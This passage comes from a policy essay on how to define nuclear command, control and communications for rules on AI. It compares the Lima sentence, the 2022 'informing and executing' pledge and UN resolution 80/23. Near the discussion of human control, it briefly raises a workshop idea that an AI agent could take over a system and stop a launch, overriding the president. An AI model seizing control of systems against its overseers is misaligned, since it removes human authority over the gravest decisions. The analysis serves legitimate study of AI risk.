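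None of these counts includes people or procedures, although the Pentagon's definition of NC3 includes both. The totals show that the network is large and that nobody has published an inventory, but they are a poor basis for measuring how far AI has spread. Ten NC3 systems using AI, for example, would be about 9 per cent of Rand's total and 4 per cent of the most recent one.

### Counting states

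Hayes and colleagues report that nine states have nuclear weapons but fourteen have NC3 systems. The other five are Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which they call NATO's nuclear delivery states because their aircraft have a role in delivering American bombs. They also include a fifteenth system to study, the former system of South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them.

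Whether the five allies have their own NC3 systems depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. In Turkey, the United States controls the bombs, while the Turkish authorities are responsible for the airbase and related facilities. Hayes and colleagues say it is unclear whether Turkish aircraft still have a delivery role. Under a functional definition, an ally that maintains and prepares aircraft for nuclear missions performs force management. But it would be just as reasonable to treat its airbases as part of the American system, in which case there are nine systems, some of which extend into other countries.

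Hosting equipment raises the same problem. American early-warning radars stand at Fylingdales in England and at Pituffik in Greenland, and smaller radars that can contribute to warning operate in Japan, South Korea and Israel. Greenland is part of the Danish kingdom, but Denmark is not among the fourteen. If hosting a warning radar were enough, Denmark, Japan and South Korea would all have to join. A definition based on reliance would include even more states. Hayes counts 35 that depend directly on nuclear deterrence, and therefore on NC3, including all of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

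### Satellites and radars with two jobs

A dual-use system serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The infrared satellites are the clearest example, because rockets with conventional warheads give off heat too. Cortino and Murphy write that the warning network is responsible for detecting both nuclear and conventional launches. Some of the network's radars also support missile defence.

No definition can divide such a satellite by purpose, because one sensor does both jobs at once. The official list and the functional definition both include the whole satellite in NC3. That is right if the aim is to make warnings reliable. It is less convenient for a government drafting a promise not to attack an enemy's NC3, because the satellite may also be helping the enemy shoot down conventional missiles.

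The nuclear explosion sensors are easier to classify. The United States carries them mainly on its GPS satellites, which also serve civilian navigation. A drafter could count the sensor and leave out the rest of the satellite. But destroying the satellite would also disable the sensor, so a list of the network's parts can omit things the network needs to survive.

Nuclear and conventional communications are harder to separate. The AEHF satellites are certified for nuclear use, but Hays notes that they have mostly carried conventional traffic. The matching command-post terminals, called FAB-T, also serve both kinds of force. Hayes and colleagues use the terminals as an example of the complexity that comes with trying to serve every user. The developers wrote 1.3 million lines of code between 2002 and 2010, and a later Pentagon evaluation found that software faults had blocked some emergency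 messages to nuclear forces and corrupted others. If the terminal counts as NC3, so does all its software, including any AI feature that a supplier adds for conventional users.

### All-domain networks

The Pentagon's plans for conventional war will probably blur the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems more than any satellite has. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) aims to link sensors, command posts and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, using AI to combine and analyse the data. Hays describes it as focused on conventional operations. The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, has no formal role in nuclear operations.

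Nuclear modernisation is moving towards integration with conventional command systems. Hays says NC3 must align with the all-domain programme, and the Congressional Research Service reports that defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems. It will be hard to keep AI out of NC3 if NC3 shares data with a network designed around AI.

Sharing could also make membership of NC3 temporary. Hays expects future software to assign tracking duties among radars automatically, whichever service or country owns them. A destroyer's radar might guard a fleet until 10.00, track a missile heading for North America until 10.05, and then go back to guarding the fleet. A strict functional definition would count the radar as NC3 for those five minutes, though an official list might never include it. Under any functional definition, the software that assigned the radar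 would be part of NC3 throughout, because choosing which sensors watch for an attack is part of watching for one. Drafters may therefore do better to focus on the software that connects the networks than on the thousands of sensors in them.

The networks could be kept separate. Some participants at the Stanford workshop wanted new American systems to be less dual-use, but the workshop report considers full separation unlikely because there are good military reasons for sharing. Cost is presumably one of them, since separate satellites for nuclear messages would sit mostly idle in peacetime.

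### Intelligence and continuity of government

In 1985 Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, wrote about command, control, communications and intelligence, or C3I, as a single subject. Today's abbreviation, NC3, leaves out intelligence, although situation monitoring depends on it. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report classifies intelligence inconsistently. It lists intelligence and surveillance among the parts of the NC3 network where AI could go, but elsewhere puts "intelligence related functions" among the adjacent programmes.

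The United States has long used satellites to check that other states are keeping arms control treaties, and Hays writes that nobody ever clearly defined the line between these satellites and NC3. The same photograph of a missile silo could serve both a treaty inspector and a nuclear planner. It is more practical to classify the intelligence product than the satellite. A report that an intelligence agency prepares for nuclear warning or planning would count as NC3, but the camera that took the photograph would not.

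Continuity-of-government links, which keep national leaders alive and in contact during a catastrophe, are harder to separate from NC3 in practice than in doctrine. According to Shanahan, American doctrine places NC3 within a broader National Leadership Command Capability, alongside continuity of government and communications for the president and senior leaders. But these missions share equipment. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, is on the Congressional Research Service's list of NC3 elements and would also carry the president in other national emergencies. The bunker at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania would keep both the government and military operations going after a nuclear strike on Washington.

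A rule that exempted continuity of government could therefore exempt an aircraft from which a president might order a launch. An AI tool that selects which officials to evacuate, or notifies the military of who is next in line for the presidency, would affect who holds launch authority even if its owners considered it an emergency-planning tool. The functional definition is a better way to classify such equipment than the name of its mission.

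### What secrecy hides

The official list is secret, and Hays notes that the Pentagon's rules for certifying systems are also classified. Very little is public about some kinds of equipment, such as mobile command posts on the ground.

Outsiders have to work from budgets, contracts, testimony, audits and old documents that governments have released. These can show that a system is part of NC3, but almost never that it is not. If a government said that no NC3 system used generative AI, an outsider could not tell whether it had kept the technology out or had left the systems that used it off its list of NC3 systems. Governments would have more reason to leave systems off the list if listed systems faced tighter rules.

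Insiders' knowledge is also incomplete. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2017 that the Air Force better understood the short-term needs of its NC3 components but lacked the resources to look at the long term. Hayes and colleagues add that governments divide their secrets so finely that people who defend computer networks may not learn what colleagues who attack them know. They conclude that nuclear commanders cannot fully understand how their existing systems work. Making the list public would help outsiders, but it might not settle every question about the boundary.

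A functional definition avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require the list. A state could declare which functions involve AI without naming any radars, but other states would still have to take the declaration on trust.

### How other nuclear states draw the line

Hayes and colleagues apply the American abbreviation NC3 to every nuclear state, which makes comparison easier but hides differences in what each government regards as one system. Public sources contain more information about who gives the orders than about where the network ends.

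Britain has the simplest arrangement, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. The prime minister holds authority over their use and writes a letter to the commander of each submarine, who opens it only as a last resort, after a series of checks. Under a functional definition, the letter is part of NC3 because it is a procedure for directing nuclear forces, but any count of ground, space and airborne systems would leave it out.

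France is more secretive. The president holds authority, but a 2008 law lets officials classify any information about producing and handling nuclear weapons. Hayes and colleagues could not establish how orders reach French submarines.

In Russia, algorithms automatically interpret data from the early-warning system while a person monitors them. According to the workshop's account, this system has to work closely with missile defence and space surveillance. A Russian official might reasonably treat all three as a single network, while an American drafter would count only early warning as NC3.

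China's Central Military Commission directs the country's nuclear forces. The forces have several ways to communicate, including sending a liaison officer to a unit that has lost contact. China may keep nuclear and conventional warheads for the same types of missile, though specialists disagree about why. If so, the entire command network for those missiles would be dual-use.

India's draft nuclear doctrine of 1999 is a rare government text that draws the boundary differently from American usage, which includes early warning in NC3. The doctrine lists a robust command and control system and effective intelligence and early warning as separate requirements. An Indian promise about "command and control" might therefore not cover early warning.

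Pakistan's 2010 law is much broader, giving the military's joint headquarters and its Strategic Plans Division authority "on all matters nuclear". Pakistan also lacks the early-warning network that makes up much of the American system.

Translation is one obstacle to a shared definition, but identical English terms can also cause confusion. In the United States, "National Command Authority" meant the president and the secretary of defense, but officials no longer use the term. In Pakistan, civilians formally lead the National Command Authority but, according to Hayes and colleagues, the army controls it. India has a Nuclear Command Authority, with a political council under the prime minister and an executive council under the national security adviser. A treaty that reserved nuclear decisions to "the NCA" would mean something different in each country.

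Similar confusion surrounds other abbreviations. BMEWS is an old American radar network, but the Stanford workshop also used the name for Russia's warning system. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer, called his 2003 book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, so the third C does not always stand for "communications". Peter Hayes suggested at the workshop that nuclear states produce a common vocabulary, "starting with the definition of NC3". They could begin by describing functions in ordinary words, which are easier to translate than abbreviations.

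### Sorting the five test systems

The table places each test system inside or outside NC3. The influence column counts only output that reaches nuclear decision-makers through official channels.

| Test system | Official list | Function | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion program | Inside: it belongs to the warning network | Inside: it monitors for attack | Inside: leaders see its picture |
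| Launch detector | Inside on certified satellites; uncertain on newer ones | Inside: it monitors for attack | Inside: its alerts start the warning process |
| Intelligence summariser | Outside: it runs on a conventional network | Inside only if monitoring includes political and military news | Inside if its summaries reach nuclear advisers |
| Parts forecaster | Probably outside: it serves weapons, not command | Inside if force management counts | Outside, unless its forecasts shape leaders' options |
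| Retaliation system | Unknown to outsiders | Inside: it directs forces | Inside with a crew; doubtful without one |

Only the fusion program counts as nuclear command, control and communications under every definition. The launch detector comes close, but its place on the official list could change if its data came from a different satellite, even with the same model.

The functional definition includes the parts forecaster but not the summariser, while the influence definition does the reverse. This is because the forecaster does nuclear work that rarely reaches a leader, and the summariser does ordinary work that might. Picturing the definitions as nested circles, with the list in the middle and influence on the outside, will therefore misplace at least one of the two systems.

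The retaliation system shows a more serious gap, because a rule that covered only systems influencing human decision-makers could miss a machine that had replaced them. In the crewed version, the machine influences the people who would launch by signalling to duty officers that the conditions for launch exist. A version without a crew would send its output straight to the missiles, so there would be nobody to influence. A rule has to refer to function as well as influence to cover both that machine and the summariser.

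## The case for a rule about the launch decision only

Governments could avoid these boundary disputes by promising only that a human being will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Drafters would not have to settle which software counts as AI or which radars belong to NC3, because the rule would apply to the decision, whatever systems supported it.

Some former officials hold this view. Chris McGuire, who has worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that people misstate the idea as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be used throughout the network and to greatly improve early warning. He said that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

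Four of the five test systems would clearly pass. The fusion program, the launch detector, the intelligence summariser and the parts forecaster make no decisions about launching, so a government could adopt or upgrade them freely. The rule would forbid the retaliation system if it had no crew, whether the trigger was a neural network or a handwritten if–then statement.

### Why governments can accept it

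China rarely discusses its nuclear policy, according to McGuire, and has consistently refused three-way arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. But after about two years of American effort, it agreed to a sentence about human control. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in October 2025 that it would be unrealistic to expect China and the United States to limit AI in NC3 as well. If they are right, rejecting a narrow rule would leave the two countries with no rule.

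A state can also pledge to leave the launch decision to a human without describing any of its equipment, whereas a pledge to keep AI out of early warning would soon raise questions about what its warning network contains. The drawback is that other states have nothing to inspect, but they could not inspect a broader pledge either while the lists of systems stay classified.

Finally, the rule still allows useful software. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that AI in maintenance carries little risk and could make the weapons safer. They also saw uses for it in checking that messages are genuine. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks, a defence website, in 2026 that the Pentagon was bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity. A broad ban could outlaw that work, and a supplier could violate the ban by accident with a routine antivirus update.

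The promise was easy to make, which is also a reason to doubt its effect. Officials who gave up nothing they wanted may not have changed what they were doing. McGuire recalled that when he proposed the promise inside the U.S. government in mid-2021, Pentagon officials asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks the language got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the Pentagon had more pressing concerns.

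### The texts

The best-known version of this rule dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and both accepted "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (The White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

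The sentence appears in a paragraph about AI but contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor any term for the command network. Read literally, it rules out loss of human control from any cause. The next sentence of the readout covers military AI generally and calls only for care and prudence. Vaddi, the former White House arms control director, would not call the result an agreement. He told ChinaTalk it was the same sentence on two readouts, which at least showed a shared intent.

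A related provision in American law does name AI. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it U.S. policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

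This policy statement does not define AI. A lawyer would have to borrow a definition, and the two in American law described earlier might classify a program that authenticates messages by fixed rules differently. The wording also fits the launch-only view poorly, because it protects message checking, which comes after the decision, and its human principle concerns the people who carry out an order. The provision assumes that the president decides and does not restrict what software may show the president beforehand.

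India has made two statements in 2026 on human control of nuclear weapons. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", according to News India Times (2026). He added that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". Misri's statement is broader because it also covers decisions to move warheads or raise their alert level.

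The table lists these alongside other national statements. Most of the others come from *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association in Washington, last reviewed in July 2026. Several come from reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers.

| State | Where it made the statement | What it reserves for humans |
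|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | "A decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by top leaders |
| China | Lima meeting, 2024; white paper, November 2025 | Control over the decision to use; "ultimate responsibility" and control of the relevant weapons |
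| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the U.S. and UK, August 2022 | Control and involvement in the actions critical to a decision on nuclear use |
| India | Statements of February and October 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons; the decision to use them |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "Meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

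The American, French and British governments have gone beyond the launch decision in at least one text. China, India and Pakistan have mostly kept to it, although Pakistan has endorsed a broader summit document from 2024.

### Four commitments or five

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists counted the United States, Britain, France and China, four of the five recognised nuclear powers, as committed to human control. For Russia it reported only "indications" that officials thought along similar lines. A year later the Arms Control Association counted all five as committed.

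The main reason is that Russia had published a new report, for the 2026 NPT conference, that is specifically about nuclear weapons. When the Federation wrote, Russia's most relevant text was a December 2024 comment to the UN, which called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI but was about military equipment in general.

The two groups also used different tests. The Federation gave weight to Russia not having joined any diplomatic initiative on the subject. The Arms Control Association counts a state that has "announced or made commitments affirming the principle", so a national report is enough. A strict reader could still leave Russia out, because a "decisive role" for people in the nuclear field is not quite a promise that a person will take the launch decision. The association calls the consensus "broad but loose". Its list covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states,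 including India and Pakistan but not Israel or North Korea.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of autumn 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced a standing dialogue on AI and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

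The White House added that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than people. A future text limiting "SI" could therefore seem to exempt the launch detector and every other system in service. The Lima sentence avoids this problem because it uses neither name.

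After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

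No written statement from the talks included Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had explained how it would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The dialogue has no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

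If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one, because a nuclear strike is a major military action. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and "decisions that SI makes" suggests that the machine could decide. A television interview is limited evidence, but there is no official text. For nuclear weapons, the Lima sentence is still the better guide to what both governments accept.

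### What human control requires

"In the loop" is the most clearly defined phrase in these commitments. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. A human is "on the loop" when the machine can attack without permission but the human can step in to stop it. In a fully automated system, nobody has either role.

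The definition was written for a weapon with one operator, but in nuclear forces several people each hold part of that role. The president authorises a strike but usually chooses among plans that others have prepared. Missile crews operate the weapons but do not select the targets. It is therefore hard to tell which of these people has to be in the loop.

"Human control" is even looser. If a system would launch after ten minutes unless the president stopped it, the president would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A government could argue that a veto is a form of control, so the system is consistent with the Lima sentence. It could hardly argue that the system meets Tewari's wording, because no human would have decided to use the weapons.

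One idea raised at the Federation's workshop was that an AI agent could take over a system and prevent a launch. This would not violate Tewari's principle, because no machine would have chosen to use a weapon. But the president would have lost control of the decision, and the "always" half of the "always/never" requirement would not have been met.

China's phrase "ultimate responsibility" might require even less, because a leader can be answerable for a machine's action without having chosen it. Britain's "human political control" puts elected leaders in charge of the weapons but is compatible with a great deal of automation below them.

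Governments are unlikely to fix this by adopting a stronger phrase. Pakistan favours "meaningful human control". In its December 2024 comment, Russia opposed using that phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Russia's objection is fair, though "a decisive role" is not clearly defined either. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

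The United States may also be loosening its standard for other weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If so, the promise about nuclear weapons matters more, because officers can no longer rely on a similar rule for other weapons.

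### When machines prepare the choice

It is harder to define what counts as the decision. Suppose the launch detector reports missiles, a second model estimates that they carry nuclear warheads, a planning tool ranks three responses, and a language model writes the summary. The president reads it and picks the first option. Every government in the table could say that it had kept its commitment because a human made the decision, even though four systems had shaped what the president believed and which options were available.

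Small details in how information is displayed could matter. Wolfsthal, in a paper for the Federation's workshop, compares a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", both of which could describe the same satellite image. Wolfsthal also asks how a president should weigh options from a very capable AI against advice from officials who can be held to account because Congress has confirmed them.

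Supporters of the narrow rule can reasonably reply that presidents have depended on computers for missile warning for decades. If relying on a machine's output destroyed human control, no recent president would have had any, and the broader commitments would be as empty as the narrow rule.

The reply is stronger for sensor data than for judgements about intent. In 1979 officers could check the computers' alert against raw sensor data, but they would have no equivalent data for checking a model's estimate of what an enemy intends. Workshop participants worried less about outputs that people could validate without time pressure than about those meant to support a rapid decision. A rule that covers only the launch decision does not distinguish between these two kinds of output.

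The rule also does not cover missile defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models to employ weapons, nuclear or conventional, without human involvement, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave very different accounts of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear strike on the United States.

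In WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argues that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. A launch-only rule would permit this response, because shooting down a missile is not using a nuclear weapon, and the rule's supporters would probably call that the right result. But commanders would still learn from the interceptors' software what was coming and how much of it had got through, and the president would decide on that basis.

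### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated systems, even when the output is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in another paper for the workshop that this bias could make the human role meaningless. If an AI system reported that an enemy had launched, Aguirre thinks the people in charge would be unlikely to contradict it. They would be left in "a decision making loop they no longer control or even fully understand".

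The evidence that people defer to machines is suggestive but not specific to nuclear weapons. The workshop report refers to a considerable literature in which people trusted machine outputs over human ones and followed machine instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Aguirre adds that people in other fields rely on technology more when the stakes are high and time is short. But the report gives no figures for the size of the effect and describes no experiment with missile-warning officers. Workshop participants asked for more psychological research.

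The historical cases seem to point the other way, since people caught the machine's error in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. But three cases are a small and biased sample, because if officers had believed a false alarm, there might have been no one left to study it. Aguirre takes Petrov's refusal to trust the 1983 alert as proof that people rarely decide the machines are wrong.

Aguirre concedes that trust in machines is sometimes well earned, because they do many tasks faster and more reliably than people. Operators can also trust machines too little and ignore a useful warning because a computer produced it. Some workshop participants thought AI might correct human bias by presenting a more balanced picture. The KGB's VRYAN program presented its officers' own fears back to them as analysis, which suggests that any such correction would depend heavily on who supplied the data.

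Another reply is that AI would give leaders more time, which a person needs to question a machine. Some participants expected faster analysis to lengthen the decision window, while others feared that it would encourage quicker decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also pointed out that governments can gain decision time without AI.

Training is the remedy most compatible with a narrow rule. The Federation recommends teaching nuclear personnel to think critically about AI outputs under stress, and maintaining skills that may fade as machines take over the work. A government could do both without changing the Lima sentence. But the sentence does not require either, and a president who accepted every machine recommendation without question would still comply with it.

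Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Liao also acknowledged there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error would start or escalate a war.

### Strategists who want an automated response

The launch-only rule has opponents, which is some evidence that it has substance. The Federation reports that some analysts favour delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems, and cites a 2024 article by Lowther and McGiffen, *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*. ChinaTalk's summary of its conversation with Vaddi and McGuire gives a middle position, that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

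The rule's wording also leaves a gap for automated responses. A leader who switched on a system like Perimeter during a crisis would be deciding to use nuclear weapons if certain conditions were met later. The government could claim that a human had made the decision, only hours in advance. Most of the national statements do not specify when the human must decide, so they do not clearly exclude this.

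A drafter could close the gap by requiring a person to authorise each nuclear launch after the event that prompts it. That would add one clause and still need no definition of AI or NC3, but Russia would find the rule harder to sign if Perimeter still works without a crew.

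## The case for a rule covering the whole system

A president who must personally authorise every launch still relies on what other people and machines report. Supporters of a wider rule therefore want human control over all of NC3, from the warning before a launch decision, through the decision itself, to the orders that follow. Some would also include the intelligence and conventional systems around it. Britain, France and the United States adopted a version of this idea in 2022, two years before the Lima sentence. But no nuclear-armed state supported a broader version when the UN General Assembly voted on it in December 2025.

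### How errors reach a leader

Shanahan agrees that only people should decide to launch nuclear weapons, and wants leaders to say so publicly. But he worries that this consensus hides the less obvious danger that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they act on. A launch decision is supposed to come at the end of a process that involves many connected systems and could last minutes or weeks, depending on the crisis. A mistake early in that process can be presented to the leader as fact.

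The first argument for a rule covering the whole system is that errors can spread from one system to another. A flawed model, or one that an enemy has tampered with, can produce a wrong output that another system uses as an input. When several connected systems contain AI, a small mistake in a low-level system can have large effects higher up, and automation bias makes people under stress less likely to catch it. Shanahan also expects groups of advanced models to show emergent behaviour, meaning results that nobody programmed or predicted.

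Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a report passes through ten models, and each is right 99 per cent of the time independently of the others, the final version will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. But systems can also check each other. If two independent sensors each give a false alarm one time in a hundred, both will be wrong together only one time in ten thousand. Adding AI could therefore make warning better or worse, depending on whether the new models form a chain or act as separate checks. The worst case is a system that appears to have separate checks but does not. For example, if one language model wrote both of the summaries that an adviser is comparing, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are correct.

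Strict control inside NC3 would not prevent this, because adjacent systems also influence what leaders believe is happening, and leaders may not know that AI was involved. Suppose the intelligence summariser condenses forty reports about a rival's missile forces and omits that one unit was on its yearly exercise. An analyst reads that the unit has left its base and requests more satellite coverage of the area, which finds more vehicles, as extra coverage usually does. By the time the matter reaches the president's advisers, two sources seem to show that the rival is dispersing its missiles, but both result from the same omission.

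That example is invented, but an adjacent system has corrupted nuclear warning before. In November 1979, a simulated attack meant for an exercise caused a false alarm, and the Federation of American Scientists classes training and simulation as adjacent to NC3. No machine learning was involved, which suggests the problem is older than AI. Officers caught that error by checking the raw sensor data, but somebody would have to read the forty reports to catch the summariser's error.

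Shanahan thinks language models pose a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear forces suggests. American agencies were already testing them in 2025, and text that a model wrote for an unrelated purpose could end up in nuclear planning without anyone marking its source. In September 2025 Shanahan judged the models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have improved a great deal since, which weakens the objection about brittleness. Unmarked text is still as much of a concern, because although better models make fewer mistakes, readers are also less likely to look for them.

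Agents can also act across networks without a person approving each step, and Shanahan warns that it is much harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it towards a task. In 2025 military use of agents was mostly a forecast, but the Pentagon's Agent Network programme has since made it an official plan.

Enemies could exploit all of this. Shanahan's examples include faked audio or video of a leader speaking in a crisis, and disinformation written by language models to distort the indicators that warning staff watch.

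Despite these warnings, Shanahan does not want to halt the adoption of AI, and sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead design and weapon safety. At a minimum, Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Shanahan also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, with the results given to senior leaders before a crisis, since they may have no time to ask during one. Bans would follow only where those studies found that the combined effects were bad enough.

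The case is weakest on evidence. Shanahan appeals to the precautionary principle, which means guarding against a grave harm before it is proven likely, because no simulation can reproduce the whole enterprise in a real crisis. That also means nobody can estimate how often such cascades would happen. Shanahan concedes, too, that some of the effects may differ little from those of the years before AI. The argument depends on how bad the outcome would be, which is a good reason to commission the studies but a weaker reason to write a broad prohibition now.

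### "Informing and executing"

In August 2022, well before the Lima meeting, France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to the United Nations on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. In it, they promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

"Informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence, and "executing" extends it to the orders. The fusion program and the launch detector both inform a decision, so a person would have to control what they do. The retaliation system executes a decision. A version without a crew would clearly break the promise, and the crewed version might too if the officers in the bunker could only follow a checklist.

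The 2022 wording works fairly well for NC3 but poorly for adjacent systems, because it covers only "critical" actions. It probably leaves out the parts forecaster, since a late spare part rarely changes what a president believes. The intelligence summariser is harder to classify. Shanahan's concern is that an action nobody thought critical could turn out to have been, so a government applying the wording in good faith could still miss the summary with the missing detail.

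The three governments' promise does not mention AI, so it applies equally to handwritten rules and trained models, and no drafter has to separate them. But it also covers automation they have relied on for decades. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat without anyone's help, and it is not obvious what human involvement in that step would be. The governments would presumably answer that the officers who confirm the alert provide it, which is reasonable, but the promise does not specify how much involvement is enough.

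The United States then tried to spread the wording through the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a statement of good practice for other governments to endorse. The original draft had nearly the same sentence, but Shanahan notes in an endnote that the published version omits it and does not mention nuclear weapons or NC3. Governments therefore made no promise about nuclear weapons by endorsing the declaration.

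The three governments repeated the promise together at the United Nations in October 2025, and the American report to the 2026 NPT conference also refers to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. This is evidence that at least three nuclear powers would accept a rule covering more than the launch decision.

### Resolution 80/23

The broadest text that states have adopted on the subject is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico proposed it in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Mexico's delegate told the committee that consultations had begun in July 2025 and that the text would create no new body and cost nothing.

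The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the votes against came from six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. The resolution is not legally binding.

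The resolution's preamble, which gives reasons but contains no requests, attributes the Lima sentence to China and the United States. It attributes the "informing and executing" promise only to France and Britain, although the United States had also made it. A reader of the resolution alone would conclude that the US commitment covered only the launch decision.

Another paragraph of the preamble lists the technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and hallucinations (confident false outputs). It got its own vote, and the Assembly kept it by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. Its delegate argued that "malfunction" and "intrusion" seemed to mix general digital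 risks with those specific to AI, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The Swiss were right, because a faulty chip caused the false alarm of June 1980 and hackers can break into any computer. But hallucinations are a problem of generative models in particular, so the paragraph uses both a very broad idea of AI and a narrow one.

Four numbered paragraphs follow, and each depends on terms that the resolution leaves open.

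| Paragraph | What the Assembly does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate" AI | NC3, control, oversight |
| 2 | Urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies keeping NC3 systems that contain AI under human control and oversight | AI, and which states count |
| 3 | Stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures | Who would write them |
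| 4 | Puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda | What the 2026 session should produce |

The word "including" in the first paragraph makes systems with AI a subset of what the demand covers, so a system without AI must also stay under human control. The demand covers the fusion program and the original Perimeter whichever definition of AI a government prefers. What the demand covers therefore depends heavily on what counts as NC3, which the resolution does not define. An American reader would assume that early warning is included, but an Indian reader might not, because India's draft doctrine listed it separately from command and control.

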